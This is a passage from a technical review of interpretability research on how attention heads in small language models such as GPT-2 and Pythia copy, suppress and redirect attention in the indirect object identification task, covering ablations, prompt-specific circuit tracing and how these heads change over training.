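| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
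| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

(Values above 100% mean that the repeated block became harder to predict than the first.)

GPT-2 medium provides the strongest evidence for shared control. Removing its five strongest induction heads has almost no effect, but a group of 47 heads is indispensable, while random groups of the same size are not. However, five is an arbitrary number, and a larger model may simply have more than five good induction heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Any random set with the same number of heads per layer must include many members of the community, which is why removing the layer-matched control set also causes a 90.5% loss. The damage from removing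 nearly half of a model's heads is weak evidence that those heads form a unit. In GPT-Neo, random removals do so much damage that Richard Wang presents the result as a caveat.

Control is also spread across many neurons. Removing the 100 neurons with the strongest links into GPT-2 small's induction heads reduced induction by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. The links therefore identify neurons that matter, but no small set of them is essential.

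Another experiment with the map gives evidence for narrow channels. Richard Wang summed the coupling of every attention head, along with the input and output matrices, to find the ten directions in the residual stream that the model uses most. He then chose the two that carried the most information about position relative to tokens. Deleting those two directions before every layer eliminated 82% to 96% of induction in six models. Many heads may therefore depend on the same few directions, so control could be shared among many heads and still run through narrow channels.

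However, the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models, so its effect isn't specific to induction. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, which means the Pythia models had largely stopped predicting text of any kind.

The map's links show only which heads could communicate. Strong coupling in the weights doesn't determine whether the earlier head writes anything along the shared directions on a given text, or whether the later head's attention changes when it does. The removal experiments test only copying, and only one community of heads per model. They show that a group of heads is necessary for copying, which is a weaker claim than that the group controls attention.

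### What redundancy leaves open

A defender of dedicated heads can accept nearly all of this, because a job that several heads can do may still be specialised. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant when studied on a single task. Two heads that are interchangeable on IOI sentences may do different things on other text. The backup heads already differ when the model is intact, and some of them copy both names.

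The 5% figure also concerns the heads that copy the answer, not those that direct attention. Removing the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit nearly eliminates the logit difference, even though every name mover and backup head remains, because spare copying heads are of little use without a signal about which name to copy.

Nor can the four S-inhibition heads easily replace one another, since any one of them alone preserves less than a third of the circuit's logit difference. Measured from the level without any of them, their separate contributions add up to 2.26, while together they add 2.86. Their effects roughly add up, as they would if the heads divided the work. Control over the name movers is therefore shared in the sense that no single head holds it, but the group that shares it is small. (These figures come from the circuit, where all the outside heads have average outputs. A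 substitute for the S-inhibition heads outside the circuit would not appear in them.)

The other main reply is that removing heads puts a model in an abnormal state. No text makes all three name movers inactive at once, so the behaviour of later heads after the removal may show what the model can do rather than what it normally does. The method of removal also matters. Richard Wang avoided setting outputs to zero because it makes heads look more important than they are.

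Replacing a head's output with its output on another real sentence disrupts the model less, because the replacement is something the head might produce on ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues did this with the S-inhibition heads, no other heads corrected the error, and the model predicted John. Backup heads seem to compensate better for a missing answer than for a wrong signal about where to attend.

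The objection about abnormal states is weaker against the links that cause self-repair, because these links also operate while the name movers are in place. The name movers' effect on the attention of later heads appears in the weights, and Makelov and colleagues found it in head 10.0's queries with no heads removed. Removing the name movers made the links easier to notice.

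## Whether the same heads do the same job on other prompts, tasks and languages

Changing the input text can test the three views of attention control without the abnormal states that removing heads creates. If dedicated heads control attention, they should keep that role when the wording, task or language changes. If control depends on narrow channels, the same signals should reappear, perhaps from other heads. If many heads share control, the combination of heads involved may vary with the input.

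An attention head may matter for the answer on two tasks but pass on different information in each. Counting the heads that two tasks share is therefore not enough to show that those heads do the same job in both.

### Sentences in which the right name repeats

The mildest change is to add to the indirect object identification (IOI) sentence. Nainani and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on two new kinds of sentence, with 200 examples of each. One inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, so both names occur twice, as in the earlier test by Wang and colleagues. The other also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice.

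| Sentences | Mentions of Mary and John | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, 26-head circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI | 1 and 2 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| One added mention of Mary | 2 and 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Two added mentions of Mary | 3 and 2 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

(Nainani and colleagues say that the model prefers Mary about 89% of the time with one added mention. A logit difference of 2.12 gives Mary 89% of the two names' combined probability, so the figure may be a conversion and not a count of sentences.)

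On the new sentences, which repeat both names, the circuit performs better than the full model. This is a side effect of the ablation test, because the original circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", which in effect marks "John" as the wrong name. In the full model, these heads can also respond to the second "Mary", but in the circuit they can detect only the repeated "John", so the S-inhibition heads always turn the name movers away from that name. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking".

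They also conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, but its high scores can't support that claim because the test supplies information that the model would normally have to work out. Their second search, which looked for circuits on the new sentences from scratch, provides better evidence. The circuits it found contained the same heads as the original. They shared 92% of the original's connections when the sentences had one added mention and 85% when they had two, and the extra connections came from the added words.

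In the full model, the S-inhibition heads still attend to repeated names, which now include the second "Mary". This works partly against the right answer, and the model favors that answer by a smaller margin. The heads behave the same way even when it hurts performance, which is good evidence that their role is stable. But every sentence in this test still contains the original IOI sentence, so the test covers a narrow range of inputs.

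### The same heads on questions about colours

Merullo and colleagues (2023) tested whether heads are reused in a different task. Their prompt gives one solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does this poorly, so they used GPT-2 medium. They first repeated the IOI analysis on that model and found all the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described.

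GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of 1,000 colour questions correctly. It always chose one of the three colours in the question, and guessing randomly among them would have scored 33%.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching on both tasks and kept the 2% of heads that mattered most in each. Of the 32 heads this selected, 25 (78%) were in both circuits.

| Heads in GPT-2 medium | Role | In the IOI circuit | In the colour circuit |
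| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads, such as 6.4 and 9.3 | detect that a name or object has appeared before | yes | yes |
| Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | turn the mover heads away from the repeated name | yes | no |
| Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 | direct the mover heads to the right colour | no | yes |
| Mover heads, such as 15.14 and 16.15 | copy the word they attend to | yes | yes |
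| Negative head 19.1 | lowers the logit of the word it attends to | yes | no |

The content gatherer heads attend from the last token to the object in the question and to the word "color", and their output enters the mover heads' queries. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to three random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

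The two tasks share the heads that detect repetition and the heads that copy. Apart from negative head 19.1, the heads that differ are those that control where the mover heads attend. GPT-2 medium therefore uses different controllers for the two tasks, so the 78% overlap is weaker evidence for dedicated controllers than it looks.

The inhibition heads are also active on the colour task, where they attend to the colours in the question, both right and wrong, and to the answer in the solved example. These colours have not been repeated, whereas in IOI the heads attend to a word because it has been. Their output slightly harms the answer, since replacing it with output from another prompt raises the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

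Merullo and colleagues suspected that the heads could help if they attended to the right places, so they forced the three inhibition heads and negative head 19.1 to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative head.

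As in the list-recall experiment, the experimenters used the right answer to choose the settings, so these gains don't mean that the model became better at finding it. The negative head lowers the logits of the wrong colours directly, so its gain doesn't require redirection. The mover heads' response is better evidence of redirection. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads' attention to those colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads can therefore redirect the mover heads even on a task where the model benefits little from it.

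Merullo and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because information about which object the question concerns may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

A negative head's role can also differ between models. In IOI, GPT-2 small's negative heads lower the logit for Mary, while head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit for John. Head 19.1 affects the logit difference more than any other head. On the colour task, it attends mostly to the first token and puts less than 5% of its attention on the colours.

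### Tracing one sentence at a time

Both studies average over many prompts, which could hide whether the model uses different sets of heads for different sentences. To find out, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every sentence. Its method, ACC++, refines attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025. Like the earlier method, ACC++ needs only one ordinary run of the model.

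1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with an unusually high attention weight. A head that spread its attention evenly over d tokens would give each a weight of 1/d. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5/d, or about 0.16 for a text of 16 tokens.
2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Each resulting piece is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 of them.
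3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every token that the head could attend to.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight.
5. Remove them from the top of the ranking until the weight falls below the threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain why the head attended there.
6. Do the same for the keys, removing each candidate at all the source positions at once.
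7. Repeat the whole procedure for the heads that supplied the signals.

The trace starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer and works back toward the input. The ranking in step 4 uses a technique called integrated gradients. For a candidate i and an attended token s, the effect is

```
effect_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) · ( C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t) ) dt
```

where C_ij is what the candidate adds to the score of token j, and p_j(t) is the attention weight of token j when all scores are multiplied by t. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the score of s with the average of what it adds to every token, weighted by attention. A candidate can therefore have a large effect by lowering the scores of competing tokens.

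Suppose a head splits its attention between Mary and John. One candidate adds 3 to both scores, and another subtracts 3 from John's. The scores are then 3 and 0, and Mary gets 95% of the attention. For the first candidate the bracket is always zero, so its effect is zero. The second has an effect of 0.45, the difference between Mary's weight of 0.95 and the 0.5 she would get in an even split.

ACC++ is therefore better suited to finding inhibition than Franco and Crovella's 2024 method, but it fixes its ranking at the start and may not find the smallest possible set of signals.

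For IOI in GPT-2 small, the traces have 85 nodes on average, compared with 205 for ACC. A head counts as a new node at each pair of tokens where it acts, so a trace can have more nodes than the model has heads and MLPs. Most of the signals lie along a single singular direction. Removing these signals changes the model's performance on IOI far more than removing random signals does. This is good evidence for narrow channels that doesn't depend on choosing them by hand.

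Even 85 nodes is a lot for one sentence, so the traces are also consistent with shared control, in which a head's attention depends on signals from several narrow components.

### Clusters of IOI sentences

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI sentences, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced every sentence that the model answered correctly, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. They then measured how different two traces are:

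```
distance = 1 − (pieces in both traces) / (pieces in either trace)
```

A "piece" can be a component, a connection between components, or a connection along a particular singular direction. Comparing the traces by component gave weak clusters, because most sentences use largely the same heads and MLPs. Comparing connections gave clearer clusters, and adding the singular directions gave the clearest. Sentences differ most in which signals the components pass to one another.

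The traces cluster by different features of the sentence in each model. In GPT-2 small, they split mainly by whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160m, they group by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma, they follow neither feature closely. Franco and colleagues conclude that no model has a single IOI circuit.

Their averages show a weaker effect than that conclusion suggests. The table gives the average distance between two traces with the same name order or the same wording, divided by the average distance between any two traces. Each range covers the two name orders or the 15 wordings.

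| Model | Same name order | Same wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because about half of all pairs share a name order but only about one in 15 shares a wording. Allowing for this, GPT-2 small's traces are about 6% further apart when the name orders differ and about 7% further apart when the wordings differ. For Pythia-160m, the differences are 3% for order and 14% for wording. Wording therefore clearly matters more than name order in Pythia-160m. In GPT-2 small, the two seem to matter about equally on average, even though order produces the most visible split.

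In all three models, most of the distance between two traces remains even when they share both the order and the wording. Some of the remaining distance must come from the names and objects, which differ from sentence to sentence. Some may come from the method, since a signal barely strong enough to enter one trace can be slightly too weak to enter another.

Traces can also differ when the model chooses the name in the same way. Franco and colleagues compared Pythia's traces for two typical sentences, one about people working at a store and one about people commuting to a station. In both, head 4.5 helps detect the repeated name. The second sentence contains an extra "to", and there head 4.5 also acts on the final "to", apparently marking it as the word that introduces the recipient. The traces differ because of this additional repeated word, but most of the other heads pass on closely matching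 signals in both sentences.

### What head 8.6 passes to a name mover

To describe the signals in words, Franco and colleagues searched ordinary text for the token pairs on which each signal is strongest. One language model wrote a short description of these examples, and another judged which of 20 strong examples and 20 random ones fitted it. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the strong examples fitted the description significantly more often than the random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

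In GPT-2 small, the median description had a recall of 85% and a precision of 68%, so a typical one fits about 17 of the 20 strong examples but also about 8 of the 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues call such descriptions suggestive rather than authoritative.

To explain why traces in GPT-2 small split by name order, one study compared the signals each head receives in the most typical trace for each order, the one closest on average to the others in its cluster. Head 5.9 receives almost the same signals in both traces. The signals head 3.2 receives in one trace closely match those head 4.7 receives in the other, so different heads can apparently do similar work. Name mover 9.9 appears in both traces, but the signals in its query point in partly opposite directions.

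| Sentence | Signal in the key at the right name | Signal from S-inhibition head 8.6 in the query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" | second item in a parallel pair, from four heads | second item in a parallel pair |
| "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" | structural or sequence-completing token, mainly from head 0.9 | token in a parallel structure that repeats or mirrors an earlier one |

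In the first sentence, the query and key match at "Kelly", so head 9.9 attends to her name and copies it. In the second, the correct name comes first, and the match depends on vaguer descriptions of sentence structure. Franco and colleagues think these are two different mechanisms, one that picks out the second item of a pair and one that matches items in parallel structures more generally.

A reversed sign is a simpler explanation for part of this. In *Talking Heads*, setting a single number along one output direction of head 8.10 moved head 9.9's attention between the first and second names. If the two name orders give opposite values on such a channel, the signals 9.9 receives would have negative similarity, as they do in the traces. But a reversal can't explain all of the difference. The clustering ignores sign, so a reversal alone would not separate the two orders. The similarity on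 the key side is also close to zero, whereas a reversal would make it negative. Head 9.9 therefore seems to receive partly different information in the two cases.

In the descriptions, head 8.6 appears to attract attention to Kelly rather than inhibit attention to Jack. This doesn't contradict the head's usual name, because the two are equivalent under softmax when the scores differ by the same amounts. The labelling method also favours attraction because it looks for pairs of tokens that match strongly. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a signal that works by lowering a competing token's score.

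The signal from head 8.6 in the Jack and Kelly sentence isn't specific to people. In ordinary text, the examples where it is strongest are mostly code and formulas, where "a2" follows "a1" or "Y" follows "X". The head may therefore have a more general function than IOI suggests, though these examples may not be typical of where it acts.

### Four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Across the four languages, including English, they had 800 sentences, in four wordings and both name orders. They traced these sentences in Gemma 2 2B and the multilingual model mGPT.

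In both mGPT and Gemma, most components that appeared often in one language also appeared often in the others. But the detailed traces clustered by language, so the signals these components pass on are partly language-specific. mGPT's traces also split by name order, as GPT-2 small's do, but Gemma's do not.

The high reuse of heads is partly due to the lower attention threshold used for these sentences, 1.5/d instead of 2.5/d. A lower threshold produces larger traces, which are more likely to share components. But it wouldn't by itself produce clusters by language.

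In Gemma, languages with more similar grammar and closer family ties also had more similar traces. This result rests on only six pairs of languages, three of which include English. The other three pairs are among Spanish, French and Portuguese, which are all Romance languages, so almost any measure that separates English from them would show some correlation.

In one translation example, Gemma seems to keep much of the circuit it uses for the English sentence and add a few heads that connect the two languages. When "Mary gave me a book and a card" is followed by a French version that breaks off after "une", the model gives "carte" (card) a probability of 99%. Without the English sentence, the probability is 7.7%. Two heads, 18.6 and 19.1, attend from "une" back to the English word "card", and together they supply about 19% of the traced support for "carte". Many of the remaining signals match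 those in a trace of the English sentence alone.

The IOI traces don't show whether language-specific signals have different effects. The model could mark the repeated name along different directions in Spanish and English, and both signals could still reduce the same later head's attention to that name. Moving the signal from an English sentence into its Spanish counterpart would test this. If the later head redirected its attention as usual, the difference between the traces would matter little for how the signal controls that head.

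### Heads, signals and effects

The heads are the most stable of the three. They recur across name orders, wordings and languages, and a majority recur across tasks. This counts against a strong version of shared control, in which a different group of heads forms for each kind of input. Nam and colleagues found unstable roles in Llama models, which is evidence that alternatives exist, but not that a model switches between them from prompt to prompt. Heads 3.2 and 4.7 receive similar signals, which is better evidence of switching, but this finding comes from a comparison of two sentences.

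However, stable heads are only weak evidence for dedicated controllers. Duplicate-token heads and mover heads are useful in many tasks, so we would expect a model to reuse them under any of the three views. In GPT-2 medium, the heads that changed were the ones that set the movers' attention.

The signals passed between heads vary more across name orders and languages than the heads themselves do. This favours describing control by the signals, because a list of heads would not show these differences. It is also a problem for the simplest form of the channel view, in which one fixed direction carries the instruction to avoid a name. Franco and Crovella had already found in 2024 that a head has many directions available and uses different ones on different texts.

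In GPT-2 medium, inhibition heads still affected mover heads when the experimenters supplied the attention pattern and the answers were colours. This supports a modest version of the controller view, in which certain heads have a lasting ability to redirect others. Whether they do so depends on the task. On the colour questions, the model relied on the content gatherer heads instead.

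## How suppression arises during training, and whether the task requires it

Studying a finished model can reveal which heads suppress a name, but not how they came to do so or whether a simpler solution would have worked. A suppressing head might form as a new, separate part, or it might develop from a head that once did something else. GPT-2 small might use one head to steer another only because training happened to find that solution. Researchers study how heads form by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. To find out whether the indirect object identification (IOI) task requires steering, they train very small models on that task alone.

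### An early preference for the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin ran IOI sentences through checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. Early in training, all three favour the repeated name. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160M model gives the correct name the higher logit in only 31.7% of sentences, when guessing would give 50%. The 410M model is least accurate at the same step (29.3%), and the 1B model at step 1,000 (36.3%). All three later choose the correct name almost every time.

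The 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. At the low point in accuracy, the model gave the repeated name a mean probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and its top prediction was some other word in 98.7% of sentences. The dip also appeared in nine other 160M training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, where accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7%.

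To locate the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" (S2) in a few early layers with its value from a sentence that has a different name there. At the low point, this raised the 160M model's logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33. A random vector of the same length had almost the same effect both times, so the effect comes from losing the original information, not from adding a new name. They also tested random replacements at "Mary", the first "John" and the token after it, and none of those effects changed sign. The information at S2 therefore harms the answer early in training, but the finished model depends on it.

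### The heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for attention heads responsible for the preference. They replaced each head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement made the right name more probable and also raised a stricter score:

```
margin = logit(correct) − max( logit(repeated), logit(unrelated name) )
```

The margin rules out an "improvement" that only moves probability from John to some third name. They ranked the remaining heads on a second set of sentences and then fixed the selection, so that heads were not chosen on the same examples used in the later tests.

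The main test replaces each selected head's output at the last token with its average output over sentences in which no name repeats. It uses an average because the output from a single other sentence could have introduced a competing name, which alone might have improved the answer. The averaged sentences include many names in both orders and share no names or templates with the sentences used for scoring.

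This test shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the value vectors that the selected heads read at the first "John", replacing them with vectors from a sentence with another name in that position. They left "John" in place at S2. If the heads merely responded to repetition, they should have kept favouring "John", but they favoured the substituted name instead.

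| Model at its low point | Selected heads | Logit difference, change with average outputs | Repeated name's logit after the value swap | Substituted name's logit after the value swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160M, released | 21 of 144 | +0.80 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| 160M, separately trained | 12 of 144 | +0.18 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.29 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.38 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

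In the released 160M model, the gain in the second column of results is about as large as the deficit of 0.75. In the 410M model it is less than half the deficit, so something besides these heads must favour John there. The evidence that these particular heads matter also varies between models. Dahiya and Blondin built 200 comparison sets of heads with similar attention and output. In the released 160M model, none changed the logit difference by more than 0.06, while the selected heads changed it by 1.09 on the same sentences. In the separately trained model, the best comparison set changed it by 0.316, almost as much as the selected heads, which changed it by 0.319.

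In all four models, having "John" at both positions raised John's logit by less than the sum of what each position adds alone. This is evidence against the idea that the model notices the match and gives a repeated name an extra boost. The early model does have some information about repetition, because a single direction in the S2 activation separates repeated names from new ones. Removing that direction lowered the 160M model's accuracy from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%, though the direction was fitted to the same 300 sentences on which it was tested, which weakens this result. A weak signal that John has repeated therefore seems to help the model before any head suppresses John effectively.

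The copying heads become less harmful later in training. By the time the models recover, replacing the heads' outputs makes much less difference, and in the released 160M model the same set of heads eventually begins to help. A head would show this change if it still copied names but now attended to Mary instead of John, or if it had stopped copying and begun to serve another function.

### A suppressing head that develops later

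At the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin again replaced heads one at a time and picked the head whose replacement worsened the answer most. These were head 8.9 in the 160M model, 12.12 in the 410M model and 11.0 in the 1B model. Each attends from the last token to the second "John" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "John". None of the three is one of its model's copying heads.

At the low point, these heads barely do this. Head 8.9 gives the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later, as the model recovers. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the early head is not just a weaker version of the later one.

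They next copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the same head of the early model, at the low-point checkpoint. They left every other weight unchanged and ran the model normally, so the copied head computed its attention and output from the early model's own residual stream.

| | 160M, head 8.9 | 410M, head 12.12 | 1B, head 11.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to S2, low point and end | 0.009, 0.934 | 0.062, 0.336 | 0.014, 0.527 |
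| Direct effect on John's logit, low point and end | −0.03, −6.22 | −0.005, −2.10 | −0.025, −7.27 |
| Logit difference at low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| The same, with transplanted head | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference at end | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of improvement that the transplant recovers | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Share that the finished model loses without the head | 59% | 46% | 42% |

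Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together recovered between −5% and 11%, so mature weights do not help merely by being mature.

The transplant succeeded, so the early model already supplies inputs the finished head can use. The head may work without a signal that John is repeated, however, because S2 is also the most recent name in every IOI sentence. To test how much repetition matters, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output in the finished models with its output from a sentence without a repeated name. The heads' attention to S2 fell from 0.93 to 0.68, from 0.34 to 0.16 and from 0.53 to 0.28. Roughly half to three quarters of the attention remained, perhaps because it depends partly on the name's position.

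The transplant leaves between 32% and 65% of the improvement unexplained, so other components must account for the rest. In the 410M model, also transplanting the mature weights of the eight heads that most strongly write the correct name raised the recovered share from 68% to 88%. A fully trained model thus gets the answer partly by lowering John's logit and partly by raising Mary's.

The last two rows of the table give reason not to treat either share as the head's fixed contribution. In the 160M model, the head contributes more in the finished network than in the early one, as we would expect if it relies on parts that develop later. In the 410M model, it contributes less in the finished network, where other heads may partly duplicate its function. Even without their strongest suppressing head, the finished models favour the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of sentences. A wider search of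 the released 160M model found 14 heads that help by suppressing the repeated name. The evidence therefore fits a specialised function spread over a group of heads better than one indispensable head.

### Logits, attention or both

The three suppressing heads attend to S2, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do, but their direct effect on John's logit resembles a negative head's. Attending to S2 is compatible with both kinds of suppression, so either comparison could be right.

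Dahiya and Blondin show only direct suppression. They measured how far each head's output lowers John's logit, and separately how much the logit difference changes when they replace the head. They did not patch the head's output into the queries or keys of later heads, the test that revealed the S-inhibition heads' role. Subtracting one measurement from the other would not isolate an effect on attention either, because the first concerns a single name's logit and the second concerns the gap between two names after all later components have responded. Each of the three heads has several layers above it, so it could also redirect other heads, but they did not test this.

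One of their experiments does examine attention. It evenly split the attention that copying heads give to the two mentions of John. This changed the margin by less than 0.02 in all seven cases they tried, so the models do not seem to protect the answer by moving attention from one "John" to the other. However, the experiment kept attention to Mary fixed, so it did not test the shift in attention from John to Mary that the S-inhibition heads cause.

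Pythia appears to use both kinds of suppression. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced its IOI circuit and found that S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers, much as in GPT-2 small. They also found copy suppression heads that work without the S-inhibition heads' output. These heads help by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right name's. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already strong predictions when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

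A head that redirects attention may have been a copying head earlier in training. Merullo and colleagues found that head 6.6 of Pythia-160m carries most of the inhibition signal to a name mover. Head 6.6 is also one of the 21 copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin selected at the low point of the released 160M model. If both studies used the same weights, head 6.6 first favoured the wrong name and later steered another head away from it. Neither study followed it between those two points, but the overlap is a reason not to conclude from head 8.9 that all suppressing heads form separately from copying heads.

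### When the head changes but the role stays

Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through all 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160M model, head 4.6 begins to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stops at about 30 billion. Other heads take over, and performance on IOI doesn't suffer. Head 4.6 is also among the copying heads from the low point at 4.2 billion tokens, so it apparently starts to copy names just when copying does the most harm.

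To check whether the method stays the same while the heads change, Tigges and colleagues classified the heads afresh at each checkpoint and computed a share for each of three steps in the circuit:

```
share = Σ |effect of heads with the expected role|  /  Σ |effect of all heads at that step|
```

The first step is the direct effect on the logits, which is expected to come from name movers and copy suppression heads. The second is the effect on the name movers, expected to come from S-inhibition heads, and the third is the effect on the S-inhibition heads, expected to come from induction and duplicate-token heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share of each effect that came from the expected heads stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed. It was above 70% for the direct effect and generally above 50% for the other two.

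These shares don't drop when head 4.6 loses its role, which is good evidence that a role can continue after the head filling it stops doing so. But with a share just above 50%, heads with no recognised role could account for nearly half of the effect at that step. Tigges and colleagues began their analysis only after all the component types had appeared, and they regard circuits from earlier checkpoints as generally not meaningful because the models still do the task badly. Their finding of a stable method therefore doesn't conflict with the early dip.

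*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Head 15.7 carries most of the information about number (singular or plural) to the position of the verb early in training, and head 13.7 does so later. The neurons involved in the task also shift their connections from the first head to the second, and some are connected to both for a time.

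Roles also recur across training runs. Dahiya and Blondin repeated parts of their study on two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford. The strongest suppressing head is in layer 10 of both models, 10.10 in one and 10.7 in the other. Heads within a layer start out interchangeable, so their numbers don't correspond between runs, and the match with head 10.7 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small is a coincidence. Replacing either head at step 1,500 changes the logit difference by about 0.002. At the end of training, replacing 10.10 reduces it by 1.93 and replacing 10.7 reduces it by 1.51. Simpler roles can also develop at similar times across runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend one token back appear at roughly the same checkpoints in every run of Pythia-14M.

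This means that a head can act as a dedicated controller only temporarily. Defenders of dedicated heads can still point out that a few identifiable heads do the steering at any given checkpoint.

### Which training data produce the dip

Copying comes before suppression, which fits the theory that negative heads form to correct naive copying, but the order alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Dahiya and Blondin therefore trained their own small models on Wikipedia text with IOI sentences mixed in at four rates. They then tested the models on names that had never appeared in the IOI sentences.

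| IOI sentences in the training data | Lowest accuracy after the start | Final accuracy, new names | Final accuracy, familiar names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | not given | 28% | 22% |
| 5% | 46% | 90% | 100% |
| 15% | 47% | 91% | 100% |
| 30% | no dip | 76% | 100% |

At 30%, the models learned the task without first getting worse, so the dip is not necessary. They also generalised less well to new names, perhaps because frequent training on the same names made them easier to memorise.

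A simpler experiment used sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of them, all three symbols were different and the correct output was the last one. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the correct output was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on the rarer type. In nine of them, changing the repeated symbol helped early in training and hurt later, as replacing the S2 activation did in Pythia. A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to produce the pattern.

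Dahiya and Blondin trained two small models only on web text. Both came to favour the repeated name, but neither developed a strong preference for the correct one. Ordinary text was therefore enough to produce the harmful copying in these models. We don't yet know what produces the correction in Pythia.

### Solving the task without steering

Adhikari asked how small a model can be and still do IOI. Each sentence is reduced to five symbols: a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a separator at which the model must answer. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is John, and after "John Mary John" it is Mary. Six names give 60 possible sequences. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or layer normalisation.

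| Model | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| No attention | each of the six names gets a probability of about 17% |
| One layer, one head | each of the two names present gets about 50% |
| One layer, two heads | always right |
| Two layers, one head each | solves the task through composition |

The first three have the same number of possible outputs, and the one-layer models also have the same number of parameters, because two heads split the dimensions a single head would have. A single head still fails, because if its OV circuit raises the logits of the names it attends to, the repeated name gains an advantage by occurring twice, and if it lowers them, both names end up below the four that are absent.

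Two heads can divide the work. One attends to the first two names and raises both. The other attends largely to the third name and writes roughly the difference between the right name and the wrong one. An idealised version is a small sum:

```
(John + Mary) − Mary = John
```

Adhikari calls the two heads additive and contrastive. They are in the same layer, so neither can read the other's output, and there is no query, key or value composition between them. The contrastive head suppresses the repeated name directly, without steering another head.

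Adhikari also reports that the contrastive head attends to the name that does not repeat, as though it had worked out which one that is. In a one-layer model it can't have. The separator's query is the same vector in every sequence, and each key depends only on the name and position there, so the score is a sum of two numbers:

```
score(separator, s) = a(name at s) + b(position of s)
```

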